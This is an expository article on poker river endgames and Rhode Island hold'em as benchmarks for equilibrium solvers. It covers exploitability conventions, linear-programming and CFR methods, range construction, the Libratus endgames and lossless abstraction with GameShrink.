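# Poker river endgames as benchmarks for computational game solving: why their size makes them attractive and what they do not test

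## Hold'em, equilibrium and how solvers are scored

A river endgame is the last betting round of a hand of Texas hold'em poker, which researchers treat as a separate game. They use river endgames, along with a few small complete card games, to compare solvers, which are algorithms that compute an equilibrium. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Poker suits this purpose because the players hide cards from each other. The earlier betting is evidence about those cards, so a poker program has to take it into account, whereas a chess program can evaluate a position without knowing how the players reached it. Full no-limit hold'em is far too large to solve exactly, but a single river is small enough that a researcher can compute an answer and then measure its error.

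### The rules of two-player hold'em

Two-player ("heads-up") hold'em uses a 52-card deck. Before the deal, one player puts a small blind into the pot and the other puts in a big blind, twice as large, so that there is something to play for. Each player then gets two private cards, and the first betting round (the pre-flop) begins. The second round follows the deal of three public cards (the flop), the third follows a fourth public card (the turn), and the last follows a fifth (the river). A player facing a decision can fold and give up the pot, call by matching what the opponent has put in (or check, if there is nothing to match), or raise. If neither player folds, both show their cards, and the player who can make the better five-card hand from their two private cards and the five public cards wins the pot. Equal hands split it. The player in the big blind acts first on every round after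 the first, and the players swap positions after each hand.

Two betting rules matter for research. In limit hold'em, all bets have a fixed size, which *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues) gives as one big blind in the first two rounds and two big blinds on the turn and river. Each round also has a cap on the number of raises. In no-limit hold'em, a player may bet any whole-dollar amount from a minimum up to everything he or she has left (going all-in). The minimum is the big blind or, once somebody has bet in that round, the size of the previous bet. The freedom to choose bet sizes makes the no-limit game much larger. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) counts about 6.3 × 10^164 states in the standard research version, against 3.2 × 10^17 for limit.

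The standard version comes from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, where research groups have entered programs against each other since 2006. In 2010 the competition moved to blinds of $50 and $100 with $20,000 per player, or 200 big blinds. This is a deep-stacked game, since human players consider 100 big blinds normal. Stacks reset to $20,000 before every hand, so each hand is a separate game. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) takes its endgames from the same setting. Dollar figures for pots and bets are meaningful only relative to the $100 big blind.

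### Information sets, strategies and equilibrium

A game tree lists everything that can happen in a game. Each branching point is a state where a player's action or a chance event determines what comes next, and each leaf is an ending with a payoff. Poker players don't know exactly where in the tree they are, because they can't see their opponent's cards. On the river, a player sees five public cards and two private ones, which leaves 45 unseen cards and 990 possible hands for the opponent. The 990 corresponding states form one information set, meaning the player can't tell them apart when choosing an action and so has to act the same way in all of them.

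A strategy assigns a probability to each available action at each of a player's information sets. An observer who knows both strategies and has watched the betting can infer a player's range, the probability distribution over the private hands that player may hold at that point. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (Wang, Beardsell and colleagues, 2026), a paper on teaching language models from solver output, treats equilibrium play as a function of the private hand, the public situation and both players' ranges. Of these inputs, the ranges are the difficult one to specify when an endgame is separated from the rest of the hand.

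Two-player poker is zero-sum: one player's winnings are the other's losses. Write $u(x,y)$ for player 1's expected winnings when player 1 uses strategy $x$ and player 2 uses $y$. A Nash equilibrium is a pair $(x^*,y^*)$ such that

$$u(x,y^*) \;\le\; u(x^*,y^*) \;\le\; u(x^*,y) \qquad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

In a zero-sum game, all equilibria give player 1 the same expected winnings, the value of the game $v^*$. Playing $x^*$ guarantees at least $v^*$ on average against any opponent, and may win more if the opponent departs from equilibrium. But against a weak player, $x^*$ may well win less than a strategy aimed at that player's mistakes.

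Equilibrium strategies in poker usually mix, meaning that a player sometimes chooses at random between actions with the same hand. Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player on the river bets $100, holding either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. If one bet in three is a bluff, an opponent with a middling hand breaks even by calling, because the call wins $200 a third of the time and loses $100 otherwise. If that opponent calls half the time, the bluff breaks even too. Any other bluffing frequency would give the opponent a reason to always call or always fold. How often the player should bluff with the worthless hand therefore depends on how often they would hold the unbeatable one.

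### Exploitability, the Nash gap and a factor of two

Computed strategies are approximations, and the usual way to grade one is to let the worst possible opponent loose on it. A best response to $y$ is any strategy that maximises player 1's winnings against $y$, and likewise for the other seat. The exploitability of a strategy is how much more it loses to its best-responding opponent than an equilibrium strategy would:

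$$e_1(x) = v^* - \min_{y'} u(x,y'), \qquad e_2(y) = \max_{x'} u(x',y) - v^*.$$

The Nash gap of a pair is the sum of what both players could gain by switching to a best response:

$$\mathrm{gap}(x,y) = \max_{x'} u(x',y) - \min_{y'} u(x,y') = e_1(x) + e_2(y).$$

Both exploitabilities contain $v^*$, which cancels when they are added. This helps because finding $v^*$ is generally as hard as solving the game. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) makes this point and adds that calculating exploitability exactly requires going through the full game tree, which is infeasible for full no-limit hold'em.

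If player 1's strategy is exploitable for 30 cents a hand and player 2's for 10 cents, the Nash gap is the sum, 40 cents, and the average exploitability is half that, 20 cents. The literature uses both measures, under overlapping names. Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Sparsified Linear Programming for Zero-Sum Equilibrium Finding*, define the Nash gap as the sum. Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2018), in *Solving Large Sequential Games with the Excessive Gap Technique*, plot the same quantity as the "sum of regrets". Brown and Sandholm plot the average. The software framework *OpenSpiel* (2019) calls the sum NashConv and uses "exploitability" only for the average, as in effect do *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) and *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026). But *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in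 Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) uses "exploitability" for the sum. A reproduction study, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), uses the average for its own results, after noting that the original works might report either. Anyone comparing curves across papers also has to settle on one convention, because otherwise two equally good solutions can appear to differ by a factor of two.

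Readers can sometimes infer the convention for exploitability from a paper's numbers alone. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) reports a near-equilibrium for limit hold'em with an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. It also proves that the value of the game to the dealer is between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The dealer's strategy guarantees the lower figure and the other player's strategy concedes at most the upper one, so the difference, 2.0, is the Nash gap. The reported exploitability is half that gap, allowing for rounding, so it is an average over the two players.

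Matches between programs are not a reliable measure of exploitability. Bowling and colleagues report that the University of Alberta's 2009 competition entry lost 18.9 thousandths of a big blind per hand to their near-perfect strategy, less than the 22.5 lost by the 2008 entry. Yet the 2009 entry's exploitability was 441, up from 267, because it had a larger weakness that the near-perfect strategy did not target. Match results are also noisy. After 100,000 ordinary hands, the 95 percent confidence interval is still 31 thousandths wide, which is more than most of these programs lost per hand to the near-perfect strategy.

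### What a thousandth of a big blind means

The usual unit is the milli-big-blind per game (mbb/g), where a "game" is one hand. With a $100 big blind, 1 mbb is ten cents. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/g, the average of the two blinds. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues give this figure in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, counting in small bets, which equal the big blind in limit hold'em. A professional hopes to win about 50 mbb/g from a weaker opponent.

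Many papers treat a game as solved at an exploitability of 1 mbb/g, a threshold that Bowling and colleagues derive from a lifetime of play. They assume a player who always makes the best response and plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand of limit hold'em has a standard deviation of around 5 big blinds, so the average over this lifetime has a standard error of 5,000/√61,320,000, or roughly 0.64 mbb/g. Multiplying by 1.64, for the usual one-sided test at 95 percent confidence, gives a threshold of 1.05 mbb/g. Even after a lifetime of perfect play, the player could not reliably distinguish a strategy with exploitability below this threshold from an exact equilibrium, and Bowling and colleagues call a game with such a strategy "essentially solved".

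Brown and Sandholm also apply the threshold to no-limit endgames, and Kroer and colleagues describe 1 mbb as a common goal. In these endgames it is more of a convention, because the figure of 5 big blinds comes from limit hold'em. An endgame begins with hundreds or thousands of dollars already in the pot, so there is no reason to expect the same spread of results. The factor of two also matters here, since a target of 1 mbb is twice as strict when measured as a sum of regrets as when measured as an average.

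Commercial poker software tends to measure a solution's error as a fraction of the pot. The solver that Wang and colleagues used has a "Nash Distance" below 0.3 percent of the current pot. On a $500 pot that limit is $1.50, or 15 mbb, which is accurate enough for studying poker but rather loose for comparing algorithms.

### Computing an equilibrium with a linear program

There are two main ways to compute an equilibrium. The older one turns the game into a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, for which standard software exists. The difficulty is how to write down a strategy.

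Kuhn poker is small enough that one can list every complete plan a player might follow. The deck has three cards, each player gets one, and there is a single betting round with at most one bet. Farina (2023), in the lecture *Computation of Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum extensive-form games*, counts 27 plans for the first player and 64 for the second. But the number of plans grows exponentially with the size of the game. Leduc hold'em, a toy game with six cards and 288 information sets, has more than 10^86 deterministic strategies. One could instead store the probability of each action at each information set, which is compact, but then the chance of reaching an ending is a product of several unknowns and the problem is no longer linear.

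The sequence form avoids this problem by storing the products. A sequence is one player's own observations and actions up to some point in the game. For each sequence, the form stores the probability that the player takes all of those actions, assuming the cards and the opponent's actions make them possible. In Farina's example, a first player with a given card checks with probability 0.1 and, after checking and facing a bet, folds with probability 0.8. The entry for "check, then fold" is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the entry for "check, then call" is 0.02. The two must add up to the 0.1 for "check", and constraints of this kind are linear. Each player in Kuhn poker has 12 such sequences, so a 12-by-12 payoff matrix replaces the 27-by-64 one.

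Let the vectors $x$ and $y$ hold the two players' sequence probabilities. The matrix $A$ has an entry for each pair of sequences: player 1's payoff at the endings the pair leads to, multiplied by the probability of the deal. Zhang and Sandholm write the equilibrium problem as

$$\max_{x}\,\min_{y}\; x^{\top}Ay \quad\text{subject to}\quad Bx=b,\;\; Cy=c,\;\; x,y\ge 0,$$

where $B$ and $C$ collect the bookkeeping rules. This is a saddle-point problem, since player 1 maximises what player 2 minimises. For a fixed $x$, though, the inner minimum is itself a linear program, and linear programs have duals: a partner problem that maximises and reaches the same value. Swap the inner problem for its dual and both steps are maximisations, so they merge into one:

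$$\max_{x,z}\; c^{\top}z \quad\text{subject to}\quad Bx=b,\;\; C^{\top}z\le A^{\top}x,\;\; x\ge 0.$$

Each of the new variables $z$ belongs to an information set of player 2 and bounds the payoff player 1 can still get there when player 2 plays a best response.

A linear program can find an exact equilibrium, but it can require a lot of memory. The software ordinarily needs $A$ written out in full, and $A$ can have as many entries as the game has endings, while the other method only needs storage proportional to the number of sequences.

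### Counterfactual regret minimization

That other route is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. The algorithm repeatedly plays two strategies against each other and adjusts both after every iteration. The adjustments are based on regret, which measures in hindsight how much better an action would have done than the mix of actions the player was using. The insight behind CFR is that regret can be tallied and reduced separately at each information set, and that doing so reduces regret for the whole game.

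After $T$ iterations the tally for action $a$ at information set $I$ is

$$R^{T}(I,a)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi^{t}_{-i}(I)\,\bigl[v^{t}(I,a)-v^{t}(I)\bigr].$$

Here $v^t(I,a)$ is the expected payoff from taking $a$ at $I$, and $v^t(I)$ is the payoff from the player's current mix. The weight $\pi^t_{-i}(I)$ is the probability that chance and the opponent would let play reach $I$ if the player were trying to get there, hence "counterfactual". The next strategy comes from regret matching, which plays each action in proportion to its positive regret:

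$$\sigma^{T+1}(I,a)=\frac{\max(R^{T}(I,a),\,0)}{\sum_{a'}\max(R^{T}(I,a'),\,0)}.$$

If no regret is positive, all actions get equal probability.

Suppose a player facing a river bet can fold, call or raise, and the weight is 1. The first strategy chooses each action with probability one third. Against the opponent's current strategy, folding is worth $0, calling $60 and raising $90. The mix is therefore worth $50 and the regrets are −50, +10 and +40, so the second strategy never folds, calls with probability 0.2 and raises with probability 0.8. The opponent then adjusts, and raising is now worth −$40 while the other values don't change. The new mix is worth −$20, this round's regrets are +20, +80 and −20, and the running totals become −30, +90 and +20. The third strategy never folds, calls about 82 percent of the time and raises about 18 percent.

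The strategies at individual iterations can keep swinging like this, but the guarantee applies to their average over all iterations. If neither player's average regret exceeds ε, the average strategies form an equilibrium to within 2ε. The proven bound on average regret shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of iterations, so making the guarantee ten times tighter takes a hundred times as many iterations. Actual runs usually do much better than this bound.

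CFR+, the variant behind the limit hold'em result, resets any negative running total to zero after each iteration, so an action that has long done badly is played again as soon as it does well. In the example above, folding's total would have started the second round at 0 instead of −50 and ended it at +20, so the third strategy would already fold about 15 percent of the time. CFR+ also gives later iterations more weight in the average, updates the players in turn and does not use random sampling.

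Discounted CFR, from Brown and Sandholm, gives less weight to older regrets. At iteration $t$, the recommended version multiplies positive totals by $t^{3/2}/(t^{3/2}+1)$, negative totals by one half, and earlier contributions to the average strategy by $(t/(t+1))^2$. They motivate discounting with a choice between payoffs of 0, 1 and −1,000,000. The first strategy is uniform, so it takes the disastrous action a third of the time. This gives the other two actions regrets of 333,333 and 333,334, and the difference of 1 that identifies the better action is tiny by comparison. CFR+ needs 471,407 iterations to settle fully on the best action, while linear CFR, a simpler discounting scheme that weights iteration $t$ by $t$, needs 970. No-limit poker has many potentially disastrous actions, such as going all-in for $20,000 into a $500 pot.

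## What defines a river endgame

Five inputs define a river endgame: the five public cards, the pot, the money each player has left to bet, a range for each player, and a betting menu (the few bet sizes a solver may consider). *Fast Payoff Matrix Sparsification Techniques for Structured Extensive-Form Games* (2021) notes that with all the public cards on the table, a player's possible hands fall into a single order from weakest to strongest, so the showdown is a simple comparison. After the start, no more cards are dealt, so the only events are the players' bets, calls, checks and folds, which both players see.

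In the competition format, the pot also determines the stacks. Both players begin the hand with $20,000 and have put in equal amounts by the time the river betting starts, so if the pot is $3,750, each has contributed $1,875 and has $18,125 left.

A poker program can read the cards, pot and stacks off the table, which matters when its precomputed strategy is based on the wrong amounts. *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) describes a program whose strategy for the early rounds covers only some bet sizes, so it treats any other bet as one of those. Suppose the pot is $5,000, each player has $17,500 left, and the opponent bets $10,000, which the program treats as $5,000. If the program calls, its precomputed strategy is based on a pot of $15,000 and stacks of $12,500, but the pot is actually $25,000 and the stacks are $7,500. Solving the river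 afresh from the real amounts corrects the pot and stacks but not the ranges, which still depend on how the program interpreted the bet.

### Ranges from Bayes' rule

On the river there are 47 cards that are not on the table, so a range has to cover 1,081 possible two-card hands. Ganzfried and Sandholm start from a blueprint, a strategy for the whole game computed in advance. For each hand $h$ that player $i$ might hold, they look up $\pi_i(h)$, the probability that the blueprint would have taken all of that player's actions so far. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each pair of hands:

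$$D(h_1,h_2)=\frac{\pi_1(h_1)\,\pi_2(h_2)}{\sum_{h_1',\,h_2'}\pi_1(h_1')\,\pi_2(h_2')}$$

The sum runs over pairs with no card in common, and $D$ is zero for all other pairs. Suppose the blueprint always bets the turn with three of a kind and bets one time in four with a hand that needs another heart. If two such hands were equally likely before the bet, the three of a kind is four times as likely as the other hand after it.

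The two players' hands are dependent because they cannot share a card. Earlier programs treated the ranges as independent because looking up every pair of hands in a huge strategy file would have taken too long. Ganzfried and Sandholm look up each player's 1,081 hands separately, multiply the results, and remove pairs that share a card. In one example hand, this step took 0.433 seconds.

That hand also shows how much the value of a player's cards can depend on the opponent's range. The program has the ten of hearts and the eight of diamonds. It raises to $250 before the flop, the opponent re-raises to $750, and the program calls. Both players check the flop of J♣ 6♠ 2♣. The turn is the K♦, the program bets $375, and the opponent calls. The river is the Q♣, and the pot is $2,250. Counting up from the weakest, the program's hand ranks 296th of 1,081, so it beats about a quarter of all possible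 hands. Against the opponent's computed range, however, its equity (the chance of winning, with ties counted as half) is zero, because a player following the blueprint would never have played a worse hand the way the opponent did. If the opponent held the same two cards, the cards' equity against the program's range would be 33.6 percent.

This procedure takes both players' ranges from the program's own blueprint, even though the opponent may have played quite differently. Re-solving that treats the opponent's range as fixed in this way is called unsafe. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015) describes the same procedure in Claudico, a program that used it during its 2015 matches against human professionals. Human players who study with commercial solvers have no blueprint, so they enter their own assumptions about both ranges. Ganzfried and Chiswick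 (2019), in *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy*, list judging the earlier play correctly among the skills this takes.

### The artificial opening deal

To turn the ranges into a self-contained game, Kroer and colleagues add an opening chance move that deals a pair of hands with the probabilities in $D$. River betting starts immediately afterward. This weighted draw replaces the random deal and three rounds of betting that came before the river in the real hand. If the blueprint always folds a seven and a two before the flop, the opening deal never produces that hand.

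The result is a complete game with its own equilibrium and value, and a solver needs no other information about the earlier rounds. Unlike in hold'em, the players cannot change how they reached the river. A player cannot choose to arrive with more strong hands, because the deal has already fixed how often each hand turns up.

### Why a river endgame is not a strict subgame

In game theory, a subgame usually starts at a single point where both players know the exact state, such as any chess position. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, note that poker researchers use the word differently. Under their definition, a subgame that contains a state must also contain everything that can follow from that state and the whole of any information set that state belongs to. Ganzfried and Sandholm define an endgame in the same way.

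A cut at the river satisfies the second condition only if it contains every possible pair of hands, which is 1,081 × 990, or 1,070,190 starting points. A cut with a single starting point, such as aces against kings, splits an information set because the player with the aces cannot distinguish that state from the 989 others in which the opponent holds something else. Adding those 989 states is not enough, because in each of them the opponent does not know that the player holds aces. By the same reasoning, the only strict subgame of hold'em with a decision left in it is the whole hand.

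A strict subgame has one starting point, and how the players reached it does not affect correct play from then on. In a river endgame there are over a million possible starting points, and correct play depends on their relative probabilities. Those probabilities come from the players' strategies in earlier rounds, which are not part of the endgame, so the ranges have to be an input. Two endgames with identical cards, pot, stacks and betting menu can therefore have quite different solutions if their ranges differ.

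### A winner or a loser

A very small endgame can show the effect of a range. Ferguson and Ferguson solve the general form, called Basic Endgame, in *The Endgame in Poker*. Ganzfried and Chiswick use the version described here, with a pot of 1 and a bet of 1. The bettor holds either a certain winner or a certain loser, with equal probability, and the caller holds a middling hand that beats only the loser. The bettor may check, in which case the better hand wins the pot, or bet, in which case the caller may call or fold.

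The bettor should always bet the winning hand, since checking earns the pot and betting earns at least that. The bet is the size of the pot, as in the earlier bluffing example, so by the same break-even conditions the caller calls half the time and one bet in three is a bluff.

What remains is how often to bluff with the loser. Call this frequency $q$. The bettor has a winner and bets with probability $1/2$, and has a loser and bets with probability $q/2$. One bet in three is a bluff when

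$$\frac{q/2}{1/2+q/2}=\frac{1}{3},$$

which gives $q=1/2$. The bettor bluffs with half of the losing hands.

With the winning hand, the bettor collects the pot and, half the time, an extra bet, for an average of 1.5. With the losing hand, the bettor averages 0 whether bluffing or checking. The bettor's expected share is therefore $\tfrac12\cdot 1.5+\tfrac12\cdot 0=0.75$, and the caller keeps the other 0.25. Ferguson and Ferguson subtract the half of the pot that each player put in, so they value the same game at 0.25 for the bettor.

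Suppose three-quarters of the bettor's hands are now winners, with everything else unchanged. The bettor would still need one bluff for every two winning bets to make the caller indifferent, but no longer has enough losing hands. Even if the bettor bets every hand, a call wins 2 (the pot and the bet) a quarter of the time and loses 1 three-quarters of the time, for an average loss of 0.25. So the bettor always bets, the caller always folds, and the bettor's share rises to 1, the entire pot.

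For any probability $P$ of holding the winner, up to two-thirds, Ferguson and Ferguson's formulas give a bluffing frequency of $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{P}{1-P}$ and a share of $1.5P$:

| Winners in the bettor's range | Losing hands the bettor bluffs with | How often the caller calls | Bettor's share of the pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0.375 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.75 |
| 3/5 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0.90 |
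| 3/4 | all | never | 1 |

The caller calls half the time until winning hands make up more than two-thirds of the bettor's range, and then never calls. A small error in the range therefore changes the caller's strategy completely if it crosses that threshold, and otherwise not at all. The allowed bet sizes also matter. At $P=1/2$, a bet of half the pot would lower the bettor's share from 0.75 to two-thirds.

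$P$ depends on all the earlier betting, and Ferguson and Ferguson write that it would be "truly remarkable" if two real players arrived at the same figure. The caller can also infer something about the bettor's cards from their own. A research endgame removes the disagreement by making the opening deal part of the rules, which both players know.

The pattern is less obvious with wider ranges. Ganzfried and Chiswick also solve a game in which each player gets a number from 1 to 10, all equally likely, and the higher number wins. In the equilibrium they report, the first player starts by betting every 9 and half of the 2s, and checking everything else, including the unbeatable 10. If the first player always has a 5 and the second player has either a very strong or a very weak hand, the first player never bets.

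They then drew 100,000 pairs of random ranges, solved each game for a pot-sized bet, and compared the equilibrium calling frequency with a common rule of thumb, which for this bet is to call half the time. The rule's mean squared error was 0.0067, a typical miss of about 8 percentage points. A formula that also used the first player's equity, a crude one-number summary of the ranges, cut the error to 0.0024, or about 5 points. These figures may not carry over to real rivers, because good play doesn't produce random ranges.

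### Limit river endgames

Limit hold'em has the simplest full-deck river endgames. Every bet has the same size, so there is no menu of bet sizes to choose, and the usual cap allows one bet and three raises. That leaves 10 points where a player must act and 17 ways for the betting to end. By contrast, the no-limit menu that Ganzfried and Sandholm used for their $2,250 pot has 196 betting sequences for each player. Solving endgames during play began in limit hold'em because its betting is simpler. Two early programs, GS1 and GS2, solved turn endgames, computing their play for the last two rounds in real time.

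Limit river endgames all have the same small betting tree, so they differ almost entirely in the players' ranges. *Computing Human-Understandable Strategies* (Ganzfried and Yusuf, 2016) describes three qualitative models that earlier research proposed for the solutions to these endgames. A qualitative model orders a player's hands by strength, divides them into consecutive regions, and assigns each region a plan, such as "bet, and fold to a raise" or "check, and call a bet". The model does not specify the boundaries between regions. An algorithm then finds the boundaries that make the two players' plans an equilibrium for the given ranges.

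The winner-or-loser game is a simple example of this structure, with bets at the top and bluffs at the bottom. The ten-card game shows why one model may not be enough, since there the player checks the very best hand and bets the second-best. In the experiments on limit rivers, the equilibrium matched one of the three models for every pair of ranges tested, and the researchers needed all three to cover the cases. Ganzfried and Chiswick also report that algorithms based on the models outperformed existing approaches. However, the researchers found the models by trial and error and supported them only with experiments, so the results don't rule out ranges that need a fourth.

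### The Libratus endgames

The best-known no-limit endgames come from Libratus, a program by Brown and Sandholm that beat four professional players over 120,000 hands in January 2017. Libratus played the first two betting rounds mostly from a precomputed strategy, called a blueprint. From the turn onwards, it computed a new strategy for the rest of the hand during play. Each computation needed public cards, a pot, stacks and ranges, so the matches produced endgames as a by-product.

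In their later work on discounted CFR, Brown and Sandholm used four of these and pointed readers to a public repository, LibratusEndgames. Two are turn endgames, with pots of $500 and $4,780, and two are river endgames, with pots of $500 and $3,750. They selected all four before running their tests, which rules out picking the games that flattered their algorithm. Wang and colleagues give the cards and stacks for the two rivers, which later research has used most:

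| | Subgame 3 | Subgame 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Public cards | 4♠ 8♥ 10♣ 9♥ 2♠ | J♠ K♠ 5♣ Q♠ 7♦ |
| Pot | $500 (5 big blinds) | $3,750 (37.5 big blinds) |
| Left for each player | $19,750 (197.5 big blinds) | $18,125 (181.25 big blinds) |
| All-in bet as a multiple of the pot | 39.5 | 4.8 |

On the first board nobody can have a flush, and the best possible hand is a queen-high straight, made with any queen and jack. On the second, three spades make flushes possible, and the ace and ten of spades complete a royal flush. The larger difference is the size of an all-in bet relative to the pot. A $500 pot is common on the river, and can arise when both players put in $250 before the flop and then check on the flop and turn. An all-in bet there risks almost forty times the pot, compared with less than five times in the $3,750 endgame.

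Papers number the endgames differently. Kroer and colleagues ran their experiments on "Endgame 2" and "Endgame 7", with pots of $2,100 and $3,750, and *Fast Payoff Matrix Sparsification Techniques* illustrates a river endgame that also has a $3,750 pot. A matching pot does not show that two papers solved the same game, because the ranges or the betting menu may differ.

The ranges are the part of the dataset that other researchers could not easily produce themselves. Computing Libratus's blueprint strategies took roughly 3 million core hours, according to Brown and Sandholm's paper on the program, and they withheld the code because people play this form of poker for money. The public data include the cards, the pot and both players' ranges, and the stacks follow from the pot. The data do not include the betting menu, so anyone who downloads a Libratus endgame has to supply one. In the discounted-CFR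 paper, Brown and Sandholm wrote that Libratus's exact bet sizes were not public and chose a smaller menu of their own, although Kroer and colleagues had already published a list of bet sizes that they describe as the one Libratus used.

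## Rhode Island hold'em, a complete game made small

A river endgame depends on ranges that someone has to compute first. Researchers can avoid this by using a smaller version of hold'em that keeps the whole hand, from the deal to the showdown. Rhode Island hold'em, which is not played in casinos, is one such version. Its inventors wanted a game large enough to be difficult but much smaller than Texas hold'em.

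### The rules

Two players each ante $5 and get one private card from an ordinary 52-card deck. They have one round of betting after this deal, another after one public card is dealt, and a last one after a second public card. Every bet is $10 in the first round and $20 in the other two, and each round allows at most three bets, counting raises. If neither player folds, they compare three-card hands made of their private card and both public cards. A straight beats a flush, the reverse of the usual order, because straights are rarer than flushes in three-card hands.

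If both players put in one bet in the first round, two in the second and one in the third, each has contributed $75 and the winner collects $150. With three bets in every round, the pot reaches its maximum of $310.

In *Towards Approximately Optimal Poker*, Shi and Littman (2000) introduced a reduced hold'em with a full deck and three-card hands while looking for ways to approximate optimal play in Texas hold'em. They needed a game for testing abstraction, which replaces a game with a smaller one that is easier to solve. Kuhn poker is too small to abstract. Full hold'em was too large for anyone to check the result, since the largest poker games solved by then had about 140,000 nodes. In *Abstraction Methods for Game Theoretic Poker*, Shi and Littman (2001) call the games they used "medium-size".

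### Grouping hands into bins

Shi and Littman began with a game that has a single betting round and 200 possible hands. They ranked the hands from weakest to strongest and divided the ranking into bins. In the smaller game, each player receives a bin instead of a hand, and the higher bin wins. In the original game, a player follows the strategy computed for the bin that contains their hand. With 20 bins of ten hands each, a player bets the same way with the 101st hand as with the 110th.

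To test this, they computed an optimal strategy for the dealer and a series of strategies for the other player that used between 4 and 200 bins. Each of the other player's strategies played 100,000 hands against the dealer's. With as few as 20 bins, the other player did almost as well as with all 200 hands kept separate.

Like the matches between poker programs, this test doesn't measure exploitability. A best-responding dealer might have won much more from the 20-bin strategy than the fixed dealer did.

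Games with several rounds are harder to abstract because a hand can be weak now and strong later. A player with the 9♠ and the K♠ as the first public card has only a high card, but any of the 11 spades among the 50 unseen cards would complete a flush. Shi and Littman therefore ranked each partial hand by the average value of all the complete hands it could become. They also grouped the cards still to come into bins, so a strategy might depend on the next card being a low diamond but not on its being the three. In the three-card game, strategies using very few bins again did well against a dealer strategy that they describe as optimal.

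Binning hands by average value can group hands that a good player bets quite differently. A hand that usually ends up worthless but occasionally becomes a flush can have the same average value as a hand that is always mediocre. Binning is therefore a lossy abstraction, meaning that an equilibrium of the smaller game may not be an equilibrium of the original.

### GameShrink

In *Lossless abstraction of imperfect information games*, Gilpin and Sandholm (2007) show how to abstract a game without loss. Their algorithm, GameShrink, merges cards only when the difference between them doesn't affect the game, and they prove that any equilibrium of the smaller game converts easily into an equilibrium of the original.

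The algorithm starts by building a signal tree, which contains the card deals but not the betting. This works in poker because both players see every bet, the allowed bets don't depend on the cards, and the ranking of hands is the same for everyone. A round of Rhode Island betting can end in seven ways without a fold. Over three rounds there are 7³ = 343 combinations, so the signal tree is at most 1/343 (about 0.3 percent) the size of the game tree.

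GameShrink then compares branches that share a parent, starting from the bottom of the tree. Two complete deals are equivalent if they give the players the same payoffs for every possible betting sequence. Higher up, two branches are equivalent if their children can be matched one to one in equivalent pairs. The algorithm merges equivalent branches and adds their probabilities. In the merged game, a player learns only which group a card belongs to.

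A deck of two jacks and two kings is enough to show the steps. Each player gets one card, there are no public cards, and the rules allow one bet, as in Kuhn poker. The full game tree has 113 nodes. The signal tree has only 17: the root, four nodes for the first player's possible cards, and three under each of those for the second player's.

Suppose the first player has the first jack. The second player may have the other jack, which ties, or either of the two kings, which win. The two kings lead to the same payoffs however the betting goes, so they are equivalent. One level up, the algorithm compares the branch for the first jack with the branch for the second. Each has one child that ties and two in which the first player loses, so the children can be matched one to one and the jacks are equivalent too. The same reasoning merges the first player's kings. Four deals remain: jack against jack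 and king against king, each with probability 1/6, and the two mixed deals, each with probability 1/3. The unequal probabilities reflect that a player with a jack is more likely to face a king than another jack. The merged game tree has 39 nodes.

In Rhode Island hold'em, cards are equivalent mainly because no suit outranks another. Before any public card appears, the four nines are interchangeable, as are the four cards of every other rank, so the 52 private cards reduce to 13 classes. After that, suits matter only in whether they match. A player holding the 9♠ can treat the K♥, K♦ and K♣ as equivalent first public cards, but not the K♠, which makes a flush possible. Counted this way, the 2,652 combinations of a private card and a first public card fall into 325 classes.

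Some equivalences go beyond swapping suits. Suppose a player's private card is the 9♠ and the first public card is the K♥. As the last card, the 7♠ differs from the 7♦ because it matches the suit of the nine. But neither player can make a flush when the public cards have different suits, so the difference has no effect on the rest of the hand.

### Solving the game

The game tree of Rhode Island hold'em has 3.1 billion nodes, and Gilpin and Sandholm reduced it to about 6 million. What limits a linear program, however, is the number of variables and constraints, which follows from the rules. In each betting round, a player has 4 possible decision points with 10 actions between them. Seven betting histories lead to the second round and 49 lead to the third. The number of sequences for each player is therefore

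$$52\cdot 10 \;+\; 52\cdot 51\cdot 7\cdot 10 \;+\; 52\cdot 51\cdot 50\cdot 49\cdot 10 \;=\; 65{,}160{,}160.$$

Replacing each 10 with a 4 gives the number of information sets, 26,064,064. The linear program has one variable for each of one player's sequences and one for each of the other player's information sets. Two more for the start of the game bring the total to 91,224,226 variables, with the same number of constraints. This was far too many for the software of the time.

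Treating suits as interchangeable would alone shrink the program about thirteenfold. GameShrink cut it by a factor of 74, to 1,237,238 variables and constraints, in less than a second. A commercial solver using an interior-point method, a standard technique for large linear programs, then found an equilibrium in 7 days and 17 hours, using 25 gigabytes of memory. The solution includes several techniques familiar to human players, namely bluffing, sometimes playing a strong hand slowly to win more bets later, and semi-bluffing, or betting a weak hand that may still improve.

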